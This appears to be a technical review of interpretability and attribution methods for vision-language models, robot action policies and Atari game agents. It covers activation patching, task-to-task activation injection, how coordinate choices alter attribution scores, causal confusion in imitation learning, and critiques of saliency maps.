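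Adding random noise is the simplest way to corrupt an image. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) did this when applying activation patching to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added enough noise to the image vectors of five models to reduce their accuracy to chance, then restored one component at a time to find which ones brought back the correct answer. Circuits found with noise can be useful in practice. In the 2026 study, weakening some of the identified components reduced the models' reports of objects that were not in the image by up to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

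Noise removes everything in the image at once, so if restoring a component brings back the right answer, the component might carry the object's identity, its position or something about the background. Noise also produces an input unlike anything in the training data.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced noise with pairs of natural photographs that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Patching BLIP's feedforward blocks with these pairs showed large effects in the middle layers, whereas with noise only the last layers stood out. The researchers concluded that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of language models had also found the middle layers important. This is suggestive, but nobody knows independently which layers produce BLIP's answers.

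Two photographs also differ in background, lighting and the animal's pose. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders tolerate small changes in context. That may be good enough for asking whether the animal is a puppy or a goat, but not for a robot, whose correct movement changes when the object is a few centimetres further left. The researchers also tried editing one part of a photograph with an image generator, for example to seat a man on a chair instead of on sand. The patching results were similar, but the generator sometimes introduced unwanted changes such as extra fingers.

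The choice of substitute can reverse a conclusion, as Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the object in an image. They wanted to know whether the model reads the answer directly from the image positions or from the words of the question, which can absorb image information in earlier layers.

One test used an image of a different object as the counterfactual. The researchers copied the activations at all the question words, in every layer, from one run to the other. The answer matched the run the activations came from in none of 200 pairs of synthetic images and in 3.3% of 61 pairs of photographs, so the model's information about the object came from the image positions.

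In another test, the model received a noise image along with question-word activations copied from a run with the real image. It named the object correctly in all 400 synthetic examples and in 81.9% of 144 photographs. The question-word activations contained the answer, but the model relied on them only when there was no competing answer in the image. A researcher who had used only noise images could have mistaken this fallback route for the normal one.

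For questions about left and right, Salazar and colleagues mirrored photographs and kept only the pairs for which the model answered correctly on both images. A mirrored photograph contains the same objects at the same sizes. But mirroring moves everything in the scene, so it cannot separate one object's position from the overall layout, and it creates no useful contrast between near and far.

Mirroring a robot's camera image puts the arm on the wrong side of the picture, where it contradicts the joint readings. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that flipping the camera image reduced success to 0% in every policy they tested. The policies may still have read the flipped images correctly, because a policy that reached for a cup where the flipped image showed it would miss the real cup. To get a consistent pair of inputs, the researcher would have to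 mirror the joint readings and the actions as well, which is possible only if the arm and its mounting are symmetrical.

Rendered scenes give the most control over the input. The synthetic images of Salazar and colleagues show one or two coloured shapes on a white background, and the images in each pair differ only in the shape or position the question asks about. But results from such images do not always carry over to photographs. When asked where an object was, the model relied on the image positions in every synthetic pair, whereas it relied on the question words in 89.9% of the photograph pairs. A circuit found in a simple simulator may likewise differ from the one a policy uses with a real camera.

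A robot simulator can move a cup by ten centimetres, leave the arm and its joint readings unchanged, and render the scene again. The shadows and the visible parts of the table also change to match the cup's new position.

The policy may not be competent in the edited scene. Grant and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when the LIBERO-PRO benchmark moved the objects. If researchers keep only the pairs in which the policy succeeds both times, they will mainly study displacements it already handles well. The pair is also fully controlled for only one decision, because once the arm has reached toward two different places, the images differ in the arm's posture as well as the cup's position.

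### Copying one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues avoided needing a closely matched pair of inputs by comparing whole tasks. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. They then ran the policy in the scene for task B, usually with B's instruction, and at every step replaced its activations with the recorded ones.

Grant and colleagues replaced the activations completely to find out whether a policy locates an object or moves to where the object stood during training. Other researchers had adjusted single features inside a VLA. Grant and colleagues argue that this cannot distinguish the two, because objects and their locations vary together in the training data, so any feature for the bowl is also a feature for the bowl's usual place. With a complete replacement, the two possibilities predict different behaviour. If the activations represent a task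 in general terms, the policy should use scene B to determine where to move. If they represent a path, the arm should follow the path from task A regardless of what is in scene B.

When the two runs had sequences of different lengths, the researchers left the image and instruction positions unchanged and overwrote only the 50 positions at which π0.5 prepares its next 50 actions. These positions need no schema because the tenth, for example, always stands for the tenth action ahead. In the main experiment on π0.5, the researchers overwrote them in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the part of the network that produces movements.

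The researchers then compared the direction of the resulting actions with those of an ordinary run of each task. In π0.5, the actions were closer to task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and the policy completed task B in only 2.6%. The results for other models were weaker or depended more on the measure:

| Model | Closer to task A, near ties excluded | Closer to task A, near ties included |
|---|---|---|
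| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The figures in the last column for X-VLA and GR00T compare the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the full action, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its layers alternating between reading from the vision-language part and processing the actions. But for technical reasons they could replace only what SmolVLA's feedforward blocks added to each activation, not the whole activation, so a weaker intervention may explain some of the difference.

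Another experiment used π0.5 trained on a physical UR10e arm, with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. Injecting the block-stacking activations under the instruction to move the toy made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. Injecting the toy-moving activations under the stacking instruction made it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. In the failed trials, the arm first reached for the toy but did not grasp it. Without injection, the arm never performed the task it had not been instructed to do, and with random activations of the same size it did so once in 48 trials.

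The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials and typically closed its gripper on nothing. When two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations specify positions in the robot's workspace, not objects.

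This is convincing evidence about the injected activations, but weaker evidence about how the policy normally behaves. Layer 17 is the last of the action expert's 18 layers, so once the researchers overwrite it, scene B can no longer influence the action. Even a policy that normally located objects perfectly would repeat the old movements under this intervention.

A technical check by Grant and colleagues supports this reading. π0.5 produces actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into an action over ten steps. When the overwritten layers fix the refinement, the policy cannot correct for its own random start, and the result is

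$$x_{\text{final}}=a_{\text{source}}+(\epsilon_{\text{dest}}-\epsilon_{\text{source}})$$

where $a_{\text{source}}$ is the recorded action from task A and the two $\epsilon$ terms are the random starting values of the new run and the recorded run. When the researchers reused the recorded starting values in simulation, the new action matched the recorded one exactly. With fresh values, the errors in two trials were 2.18 and 3.73, although the action itself had a size of only 1.03. The physical experiments reused the recorded values, so the 50 trials with moved objects were close to playing back a recording. The main simulation experiments did not reuse them. A counterfactual pair for a policy of this kind should therefore share its random numbers too.

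Without injection, the same physical policy reached the moved object when given the matching instruction, so it can use the camera to locate an object, at least for shifts of 10 to 15 centimetres. Plausibly, earlier parts of the network locate the object and the last layers hold only the resulting movement. The sharp drop on LIBERO-PRO is better evidence that π0.5 relies on familiar locations in ordinary use, since nobody altered its activations in that test.

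Grant and colleagues also mixed the recorded activations with the live ones, which leaves scene B some influence. When recorded activations made up a quarter of the mix, 4 of 35 episodes resembled task A, and at half, 34 did. Recorded activations can therefore dominate live ones given equal weight, but this does not show how the policy computed the recorded ones. The researchers acknowledge that they did not distinguish positions fixed in the workspace from positions relative to the rest of the scene. They suggest moving the entire simulated world as a block to tell the two apart.

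The experiment also tested phases as units of time. In one set of simulated tasks, matching the recordings step by step made the actions resemble task A in 100% of episodes, compared with 94.4% for matching by the path of the hand, 83.3% for matching by whether the gripper was open or closed, and 87.0% for shuffling the recorded steps. Aligning phases by gripper state therefore worked no better than random order. This result may reflect the intervention more than the phases, because overwriting the last layers forces the recorded actions on the policy whenever they arrive.

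An earlier intervention, which relied on tokens, produced a clearer result. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length so that the token positions still lined up. The policy then completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. When they patched in the average activations of the real instruction at the instruction positions, it completed 137 of 150. The policy still had to work out its movements from the camera image, but the patched activations came from runs in the same scene, so this experiment cannot show whether the activations represent objects or locations either.

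### When gradient estimates fail

The tools used in these experiments come from work on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists seven properties of language models that the tools depend on, including a single main stream of activations, layers of the same kind, one pass through the network per output, and a target token that a researcher can check. A VLA lacks two to six of them, depending on its design. According to the guide, the tools still return plausible numbers when these properties are missing, but the numbers no longer have the same meaning.

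π0.5 illustrates several of these differences. It has separate streams for vision-language processing and for action, it refines each action over ten steps, and it has no target token. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore measured how far its output was from a recorded demonstration. They used the same demonstration even when they had reversed a direction in the instruction, so their method detects whether the instruction influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

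Results reported in October 2026 show how well attribution patching predicts the effects of real patching in two VLAs. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 across the layers and instruction changes tested. In π0.5, it was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Attribution patching's worst errors in π0.5 occurred when the researchers reversed directions such as "left" and "right". In four layers, the method predicted an effect close to zero or slightly positive, while real patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation between the predicted and real rankings from 0.097 to 0.251, but the predicted effect sizes remained almost unrelated to the real ones.

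Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear estimate becomes less accurate as a change passes through more layers. Depth alone cannot explain the difference between the models, because GR00T N1.7's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's has 18. Both models use flow matching, but they differ in how information from the image and instruction reaches the action module. The study did not isolate this as the cause.

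Nobody can yet predict which models suit attribution patching, so a researcher who uses it on a new VLA needs to check a sample of its estimates against activation patching. The good result for GR00T N1.7 covers only changes to the instruction. Moving a cup changes many image patches at once, and nobody has yet shown that the gradient estimate remains accurate for such a change.

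## Named state variables as units

A joint reading is the robot policy input most like a token, because it has a readable meaning that stays the same in every observation. But the network may not keep it separate from the other readings, and any score assigned to it depends on the coordinates engineers use to record it.

### What a state vector contains

A state vector is a list of numbers in which each entry has a fixed physical meaning. For a robot arm, it can be as short as seven joint angles and the gripper opening. A legged robot usually needs a longer one because it also has to balance. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated A1, a four-legged robot, nine kinds of reading totaling 64 numbers. Each of the 12 joints has a position, a velocity and a torque, which makes 36 numbers. The four feet add 12 coordinates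 and four contact signals. The last 12 numbers are the body's position, its linear and angular velocity, and the direction of gravity as seen from the body.

On a real robot, software would calculate the foot positions from the joint positions and estimate the body's linear velocity from the leg movements and the acceleration. Two entries in the state vector with different names can therefore carry the same information. If a researcher changes a joint position without updating the foot position, the vector describes a pose the robot cannot take.

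### How the readings enter a policy

Small networks, which are common in legged robots, take sensor readings directly as inputs. Each reading has its own input node and its own weight to every neuron in the first layer. A researcher can score each reading and trace its connections, although each first-layer neuron also receives all the other readings.

A transformer policy often turns the whole list into one vector with one position in the sequence. Three of the five designs that Zhao and colleagues built for π0.5 work this way, and so does the state token in CogACT2. In the simplest version, the network multiplies each reading $s_i$ by a learned vector $w_i$ and adds the results to a constant $b$:

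$$h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,w_i$$

Attribution still works for each reading. The rate at which an output $f$ changes with reading $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}=w_i^{\top}\,\nabla_h f$$

so the elbow and the shoulder have separate gradients, and therefore separate integrated gradients. A researcher can also compute Shapley values by replacing readings before the multiplication.

Circuits do not carry over in the same way. Suppose two readings, 2 and 3, have learned vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and $b$ is zero. Then $h$ is (5, 3). In another run the readings are 2 and 7, and $h$ is (9, 7). Copying $h$ from one run to the other transfers both readings. A researcher could change only the second reading by adding 4 × (1, 1) to the first run's $h$, but that is the same as changing the reading from 3 to 7 before the network runs.

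From the first layer onward, the network mixes the readings with one another and with the image, and the position has only one vector. A researcher can define an edge from "the body's readings" to an attention head in layer 10, but not from "the elbow". The elbow angle may still correspond to some direction within the vector, but the researcher has to analyse the network's internal features to find it, because the input's division into named variables no longer helps.

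Writing the joint readings as text gives each one its own token positions. In the text version of π0.5, each number takes about four tokens, and a schema like the one Haklay and colleagues use could label the elbow reading's tokens "elbow" in every example. The text also remains valid when one number is replaced with another.

Digits are poor units for a quantity. When a reading rises from level 199 to level 200, every digit changes, although the joint has barely moved. Gradients also cannot pass through the rounding step. A researcher can compute integrated gradients for the digits' vectors, but a point halfway between the vectors for "1" and "2" does not correspond to any number the policy has received. Replacing the whole number and running the policy again is safer.

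### The same posture in two coordinate systems

Even when each reading has its own score, the score depends on how engineers describe the body. Take a two-link arm that moves in a vertical plane. The upper arm points 40 degrees above the horizontal. The elbow bends the forearm back by 10 degrees, so the forearm points 30 degrees above the horizontal. The policy's output equals the forearm's angle, and the baseline is a straight, horizontal arm with every angle at zero.

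If the state vector contains the shoulder angle and the elbow angle, the output is their sum, and the shoulder scores 40 and the elbow −10. If the vector instead contains the shoulder angle and the forearm's angle to the horizontal, the output is the forearm angle, and the shoulder scores 0 and the forearm 30. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same four scores because the output is linear in both cases.

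Both calculations use the same arm, policy and baseline posture, but removing the shoulder reading means something different in each. With relative angles, the shoulder drops to zero and the elbow stays at −10 degrees, so the forearm points 10 degrees below the horizontal. With the other coordinates, the shoulder drops to zero and the forearm still points 30 degrees above the horizontal, which would require the elbow to bend to 30 degrees.

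A specific question can determine which coordinates to use. Suppose each joint has an encoder, a sensor that measures its angle relative to the previous link, and a researcher asks what would happen if the shoulder encoder failed and reported zero. The software would then calculate a forearm angle of −10 degrees, even for a policy that receives only absolute angles. Relative angles give the right answer here because each one is measured by a single encoder, which is the part that can fail. This argument doesn't apply to a question as broad as "how important is the shoulder?"

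### Scores that survive a change of coordinates

The two scores add up to 30 in both coordinate systems because the two angles are the policy's only inputs. When the policy has other inputs as well, the arm's total can change too.

Chen and colleagues show this with a model that predicts whether a borrower will default:

$$\sigma(p+2q+r-10)$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to 1 for large positive ones. The inputs are the number of payments less than three months late ($p$), the number more than three months late ($q$), and income ($r$). We group $p$ and $q$ because both count late payments. For one borrower, $(p, q, r) = (0, 40, 20)$, and the baseline is zero for all three inputs.

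At the baseline the output is almost 0. Either $q$ or $r$ is enough to bring it almost to 1, and $p$ changes nothing because its value is already zero. Whichever of $q$ and $r$ is added first accounts for nearly all of the increase, so each has a Shapley value of about 1/2. The late payments score about 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.

Now the bank records the total number of late payments, $t=p+q$, in place of $p$. The same model becomes $\sigma(t+q+r-10)$, and the borrower's values are (40, 40, 20). (The paper prints them as (20, 20, 20), which leads to the same scores.) Any one of the three inputs is enough, so each scores about 1/3. The two late-payment inputs, $t$ and $q$, together score about 2/3, although the borrower and the predictions are unchanged.

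Integrated gradients gives the late payments a total of about 0.8 under either form of record. The number inside $\sigma$ rises from −10 at the baseline to 90 at the real input, and the late payments supply 80 of those 100 points in both cases. Chen and colleagues prove that integrated gradients preserves a group's total under any invertible affine change within the group, meaning one that uses only fixed multiples, sums and constants. Such a change keeps the path from baseline to input straight. Switching between relative and absolute joint angles is affine.

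The late payments have a group Shapley value of 1/2 in both versions, because the calculation either includes the whole group or leaves it out.

Many changes of coordinates in robotics are not affine, and these can change integrated-gradients scores. Suppose a one-metre, single-link arm rises from horizontal to vertical, and the output is the height of the hand multiplied by the gripper opening. The height and the opening both start at 0 and end at 1. If the state vector contains the height, integrated gradients gives the arm and the gripper 1/2 each. If it contains the joint angle instead, the height is the sine of the angle, and the path from baseline to input passes through different combinations of height and gripper opening. The gripper's score is then $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, and the arm's is 0.36. The group Shapley value is 1/2 for each either way. Chen and colleagues report a similar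 shift for a model of bankruptcy. When they replaced a company's earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets, the group's integrated-gradients total fell from 0.58 to 0.49 and its ordinary Shapley total from 0.66 to 0.50.

Chen and colleagues recommend grouping features that describe the same characteristic into one unit when there is no single reasonable way to record them. This applies to joint angles, but grouping them means that a score of 30 for the whole two-link arm no longer distinguishes the shoulder from the elbow.

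The Owen value partly solves this by dividing the group's Shapley value among its members with a second Shapley calculation inside the group. The group's total stays fixed, but the members' shares still depend on the coordinates. In the borrower example, the two payment entries get 0 and 1/2 under the original record and 1/4 each under the new one. For the two-link arm, the Owen values are again 40 and −10 in one system and 0 and 30 in the other.

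### What a legged robot needs to sense

Yu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to named variables. They trained policies with all 64 readings for three skills: getting up after a fall, trotting, and bounding. At each instant, they computed the score of every reading for every motor command, with zero as the baseline, and added up the absolute values. They then subtracted the average score, set negative results to zero, and summed over the whole movement. They defined the importance of each kind of reading as the average over its numbers, as a share of the total.

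Four of the nine kinds of state variable accounted for about 80% of the importance: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. The direction of gravity mattered most while the robot was rolling over after a fall, and joint positions mattered most once it was standing up.

These percentages depend partly on taking absolute values and averaging within each kind. Integrated gradients protects a group's total from changes of coordinates, but with absolute values the total can change. For the two-link arm, the absolute scores add up to 50 with relative angles and 30 with the other coordinates. Averaging can change the ranking. If 12 joint positions scored 2 each and three gravity numbers scored 3 each, gravity would rank above joint positions by average but below them by sum.

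The zero baseline is harder to defend. The A1's knee angle ranges from 52.5 to 154.5 degrees, so the knee cannot reach zero. The direction of gravity is a unit vector, so setting all three components to zero does not describe any orientation. Integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Unless the network receives rescaled angles, this inflates the attribution of the knee angle, which is never near zero, relative to that of a velocity, which often is.

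The importance ranking also depends on which variables it includes. The trotting and bounding policies received two numbers from an internal clock that marks the point reached in each stride, in addition to sensor readings. The clock accounted for 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any kind of sensor reading. Yu and colleagues left it out of the main ranking because they wanted to compare sensors.

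Besides using the scores, they trained new policies with only the most important readings for each skill, 15 numbers for getting up, 18 for trotting and 21 for bounding. The trotting and bounding policies also received the clock. Averaged over five measures such as speed and body height, the new policies reached 94.7% of the full versions' performance for getting up, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding. Policies trained on the five less important kinds of readings reached only 11.7% of the full version's forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. For getting up, the best policy without the important readings performed about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

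This is good evidence that the selected readings are enough to learn these skills. The comparison is confounded, however, because the policies with fewer readings also started training from hand-chosen poses, while the full versions started from random ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about which readings the original networks used. Foot positions scored low, but a network can compute them from joint positions, so a new policy without them could do well whether or not the old one relied on them.

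### Readings that predict an action without causing it

A high score for a variable can accurately describe a policy and still reveal a fault in it. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) divides the information in each observation into causes, which influenced the expert's actions, and nuisance variables, which did not. The standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. As the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, a policy whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. Masking the dashboard removes this shortcut, even though it also removes information.

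Testing the policy on more of the expert's recordings will not expose the fault, because the light comes on with the braking in those recordings too. The fault appears when the policy drives the car, because it brakes only when the light is on, and braking is what turns the light on.

A policy can learn the wrong behavior from a named state variable. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Others receive a history of observations and learn to repeat their last action. Researchers disagree about whether to call this causal confusion or attribute it to the difference between the situations the expert encountered and those the policy encounters. According to the paper, asking the expert for corrections while the policy runs is a general but expensive remedy, and otherwise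 each instance has so far needed its own fix.

An attribution for the braking policy would correctly give the dashboard light a high score, but that score would not mean the light is a good reason to brake. The advantage of named variables is that a person can spot the problem. An engineer who sees that a variable named "speed" gets most of the credit for staying still has a reason to investigate.

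Joint readings in robot demonstrations carry a similar risk. The arm's posture often predicts its next movement, partly because successive readings are nearly identical. In the kitchen tasks of Zhao and colleagues, adding proprioception raised success only slightly. An attribution method could therefore credit joint readings with a large share of a policy's output even though a version trained without them would do almost as well. Measuring the difference in success requires training both versions, because attribution on a single policy can't show it.

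### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A state vector can also name things outside the robot's body, if a simulator or an object detector supplies them. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave agents for nine Atari games, including Pong, the position, size and colour of each object, along with relations such as the distance between two objects. They trained a small network on these variables and then fitted a decision tree to imitate it. The tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person can follow every step.

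In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a game's score can range from −21 to 21. The agent with named variables averaged 17.2, and a similarly trained agent that saw only pixels averaged 16.4. Random play scores −20.7.

The decision tree that Delfosse and colleagues examined showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The paddle may even be the more reliable signal, since the ball flickers on the screen.

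Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept playing. Both agents fell to about the level of random play. When they removed the opponent from the list of variables and retrained the first agent, it scored 17.5 and could also play against the invisible opponent.

Two earlier papers hinted at this behaviour. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found that as the ball approached a strong pixel agent, the agent's output was sensitive to little besides its own paddle. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball is.

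The tree does not directly show how the pixel agent works, and it may not accurately describe the network it imitates. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, extracted sets of if-then rules from Pong networks that used named variables. In one case the network scored 17.4 and its rules 4.8; in another, the network scored 17.0 and its rules −15.8. These results show that a readable imitation can miss much of what a network does, but they do not discredit the tree of Delfosse and colleagues, which was extracted by a different method.

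The pixel agent is a separate network with different inputs, so the tree supplied only a hypothesis about it, and hiding the paddle tested that hypothesis. The result shows that the pixel agent needs the paddle to be visible, but not that it ignores the ball or compares the heights of the two paddles. The agent had also never seen a screen with only one paddle, so the unfamiliar picture might have caused the failure.

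A follow-up experiment largely removes that last objection. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, kept the opponent's paddle visible but froze it whenever the ball was travelling toward the agent. Every object looks normal in this version, and only the link between paddle and ball is broken. The game is also easier for people, whose scores improved. The researchers tested pixel agents from six training methods:

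| Training method | Original game | Paddle frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Scores collapsed for five of the six agents, which is strong evidence that they relied on the movement of the opponent's paddle. IMPALA's small drop is within the uncertainty of the scores, so learning Pong from pixels does not always produce this dependence. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training procedure may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The five failing agents may still combine the paddle with the ball in different ways. A researcher could check by holding the ball still, placing the opponent's paddle at many heights, and recording where each agent moves.

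In the same study, colour changes hardly affected agents with named variables, but most changes to the game's rules still lowered their scores sharply. The Pong agent still learned the shortcut, although naming the variables made it easy to see and remove.

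## Pixels and image regions as units

A researcher can score the pixels of an image without first identifying anything in it. A saliency map gives each pixel or small region an attribution score and overlays the scores on the image as a heat map. Researchers made many such maps for agents that play Atari games and now make them for vision-language-action models (VLAs). Each kind of score measures something narrower than what the agent is looking at, which is how people often interpret the bright areas.

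### Gradients, blurs and painted-over objects

The simplest score is a gradient. Many game-playing agents estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ when the screen shows $s$. The gradient score of pixel $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s_i}$$

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used pixel gradients, a method from work on image classifiers, to compare two parts of an Atari agent. A pixel's gradient measures how fast $Q$ would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. It does not measure the effect of removing the object shown there, which would be a large change to many pixels. If $Q$ has levelled off, a pixel can have a gradient of zero and still belong to an object the agent needs.

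*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* replaced the gradient with a local blur:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M_{ij})+A\odot M_{ij},\qquad S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert u(I)-u(I')\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the current frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a soft-edged spot centred on row $i$ and column $j$. The vector $u$ contains the logits, which the network converts into action probabilities.

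The score $S_{ij}$ measures how far the logits move when one spot is blurred. Because the change is squared, the score does not show its direction. Blurring an evenly coloured area alters nothing, so the area scores zero even if the agent relies on its colour. The score can also be high when behaviour stays the same. If a blur adds 1 to every logit in a game with six actions, the score is ½ × 6 = 3, but the action probabilities do not change.

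The agents in that paper have a memory, and the method blurs only the latest frame. The approaching ball in Pong got a low score because blurring it for one frame made little difference. The agent may already have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, scored whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, then paints over it in the background colour to produce a new screen $s_o$. The object's score is

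$$w_o=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive score means the agent's estimate of future reward falls when the object disappears from the picture. Adding up the scores of the object's pixels generally doesn't give $w_o$, because of the limits on single-feature scores described earlier.

Iyer and colleagues also tested whether people could use these maps. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

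Matching objects to stored pictures works well for Atari because a ghost looks nearly the same wherever it appears. It is much harder for a robot because a cup's appearance changes with distance, lighting and viewpoint. In a game, the game's own records can be used instead of stored pictures. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes maps made by changing an object's properties, such as turning a friend into an enemy, so that all the relevant pixels change together.

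### What researchers concluded from the maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how other researchers had used saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers treated bright regions as a sign of the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. One such explanation was that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for the next race.

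Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one, the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers altered the input, for example by adding an object, and observed the response.

Some claims were hard to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour follows.

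They also distinguish three kinds of change to an image. The distinction depends on the game state, the program's record of where everything is, which it uses to draw the screen.

| Change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Altered | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Altered | Altered | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
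| Fat-hand | Altered | Altered | Altered | Moving the player to a new position |

In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others. The same change can preserve one concept and disturb another. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways keeps the shape of a gap in it but changes the gap's distance from the ball.

Gradient and blur methods mainly distort the image. No game state would produce a screen with one smudged spot, so these methods share the problem of unrealistic inputs described earlier.

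### Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using a version of the Atari games with an editable game state. They trained agents to play two of the games and made gradient, blur and object maps of the edited scenes.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce along the top and destroy many bricks quickly. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* reported that the site of a tunnel suddenly became salient and stayed salient until the tunnel was finished. One possible explanation is that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims at it.

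If that were true, Atrey and colleagues reasoned, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not reappear there. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

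Suppose the tunnel is near the left edge of the wall. The agent might respond to a gap in the bricks wherever it appears, or it might have learned a routine that depends on the left edge. Blurring the gap could change the output in either case, so it would not show which explanation is right. Moving the gap to the right distinguishes the two, because the response should follow the gap only in the first case. The edited screen is also one the game could have drawn.

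Atrey and colleagues note that a researcher could produce the same Breakout images by editing pixels. The new picture has to match a possible state of the game. Editing the state directly is safer because the program redraws everything consistently and carries the change into later frames.

The Breakout result is weaker evidence about aiming than about saliency. The study measured how bright the tunnel was on the saliency map, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels in every position even if its dependence on their pixels varied with position. A more direct test would place a tunnel at each position in turn and record where the agent sends the ball.

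Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to travel along every passage while avoiding enemies, and the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route. They altered the score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
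- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Results were averaged over 50 runs for each change. The agent earned less reward to varying degrees, usually because it died early, so its behaviour depended on the displayed score. But the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in ordinary play. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, and it was statistically significant for only one of the four changes. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to the score would do the most harm.

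The last claim came from watching the saliency maps, where enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. One enemy showed a weak but statistically significant tendency to be more salient when near. When the researchers moved the enemies closer and farther away, all five correlations fell between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant. The pattern people thought they saw was very weak at best, although a straight-line fit could miss an effect that begins only when an enemy is a few steps away.

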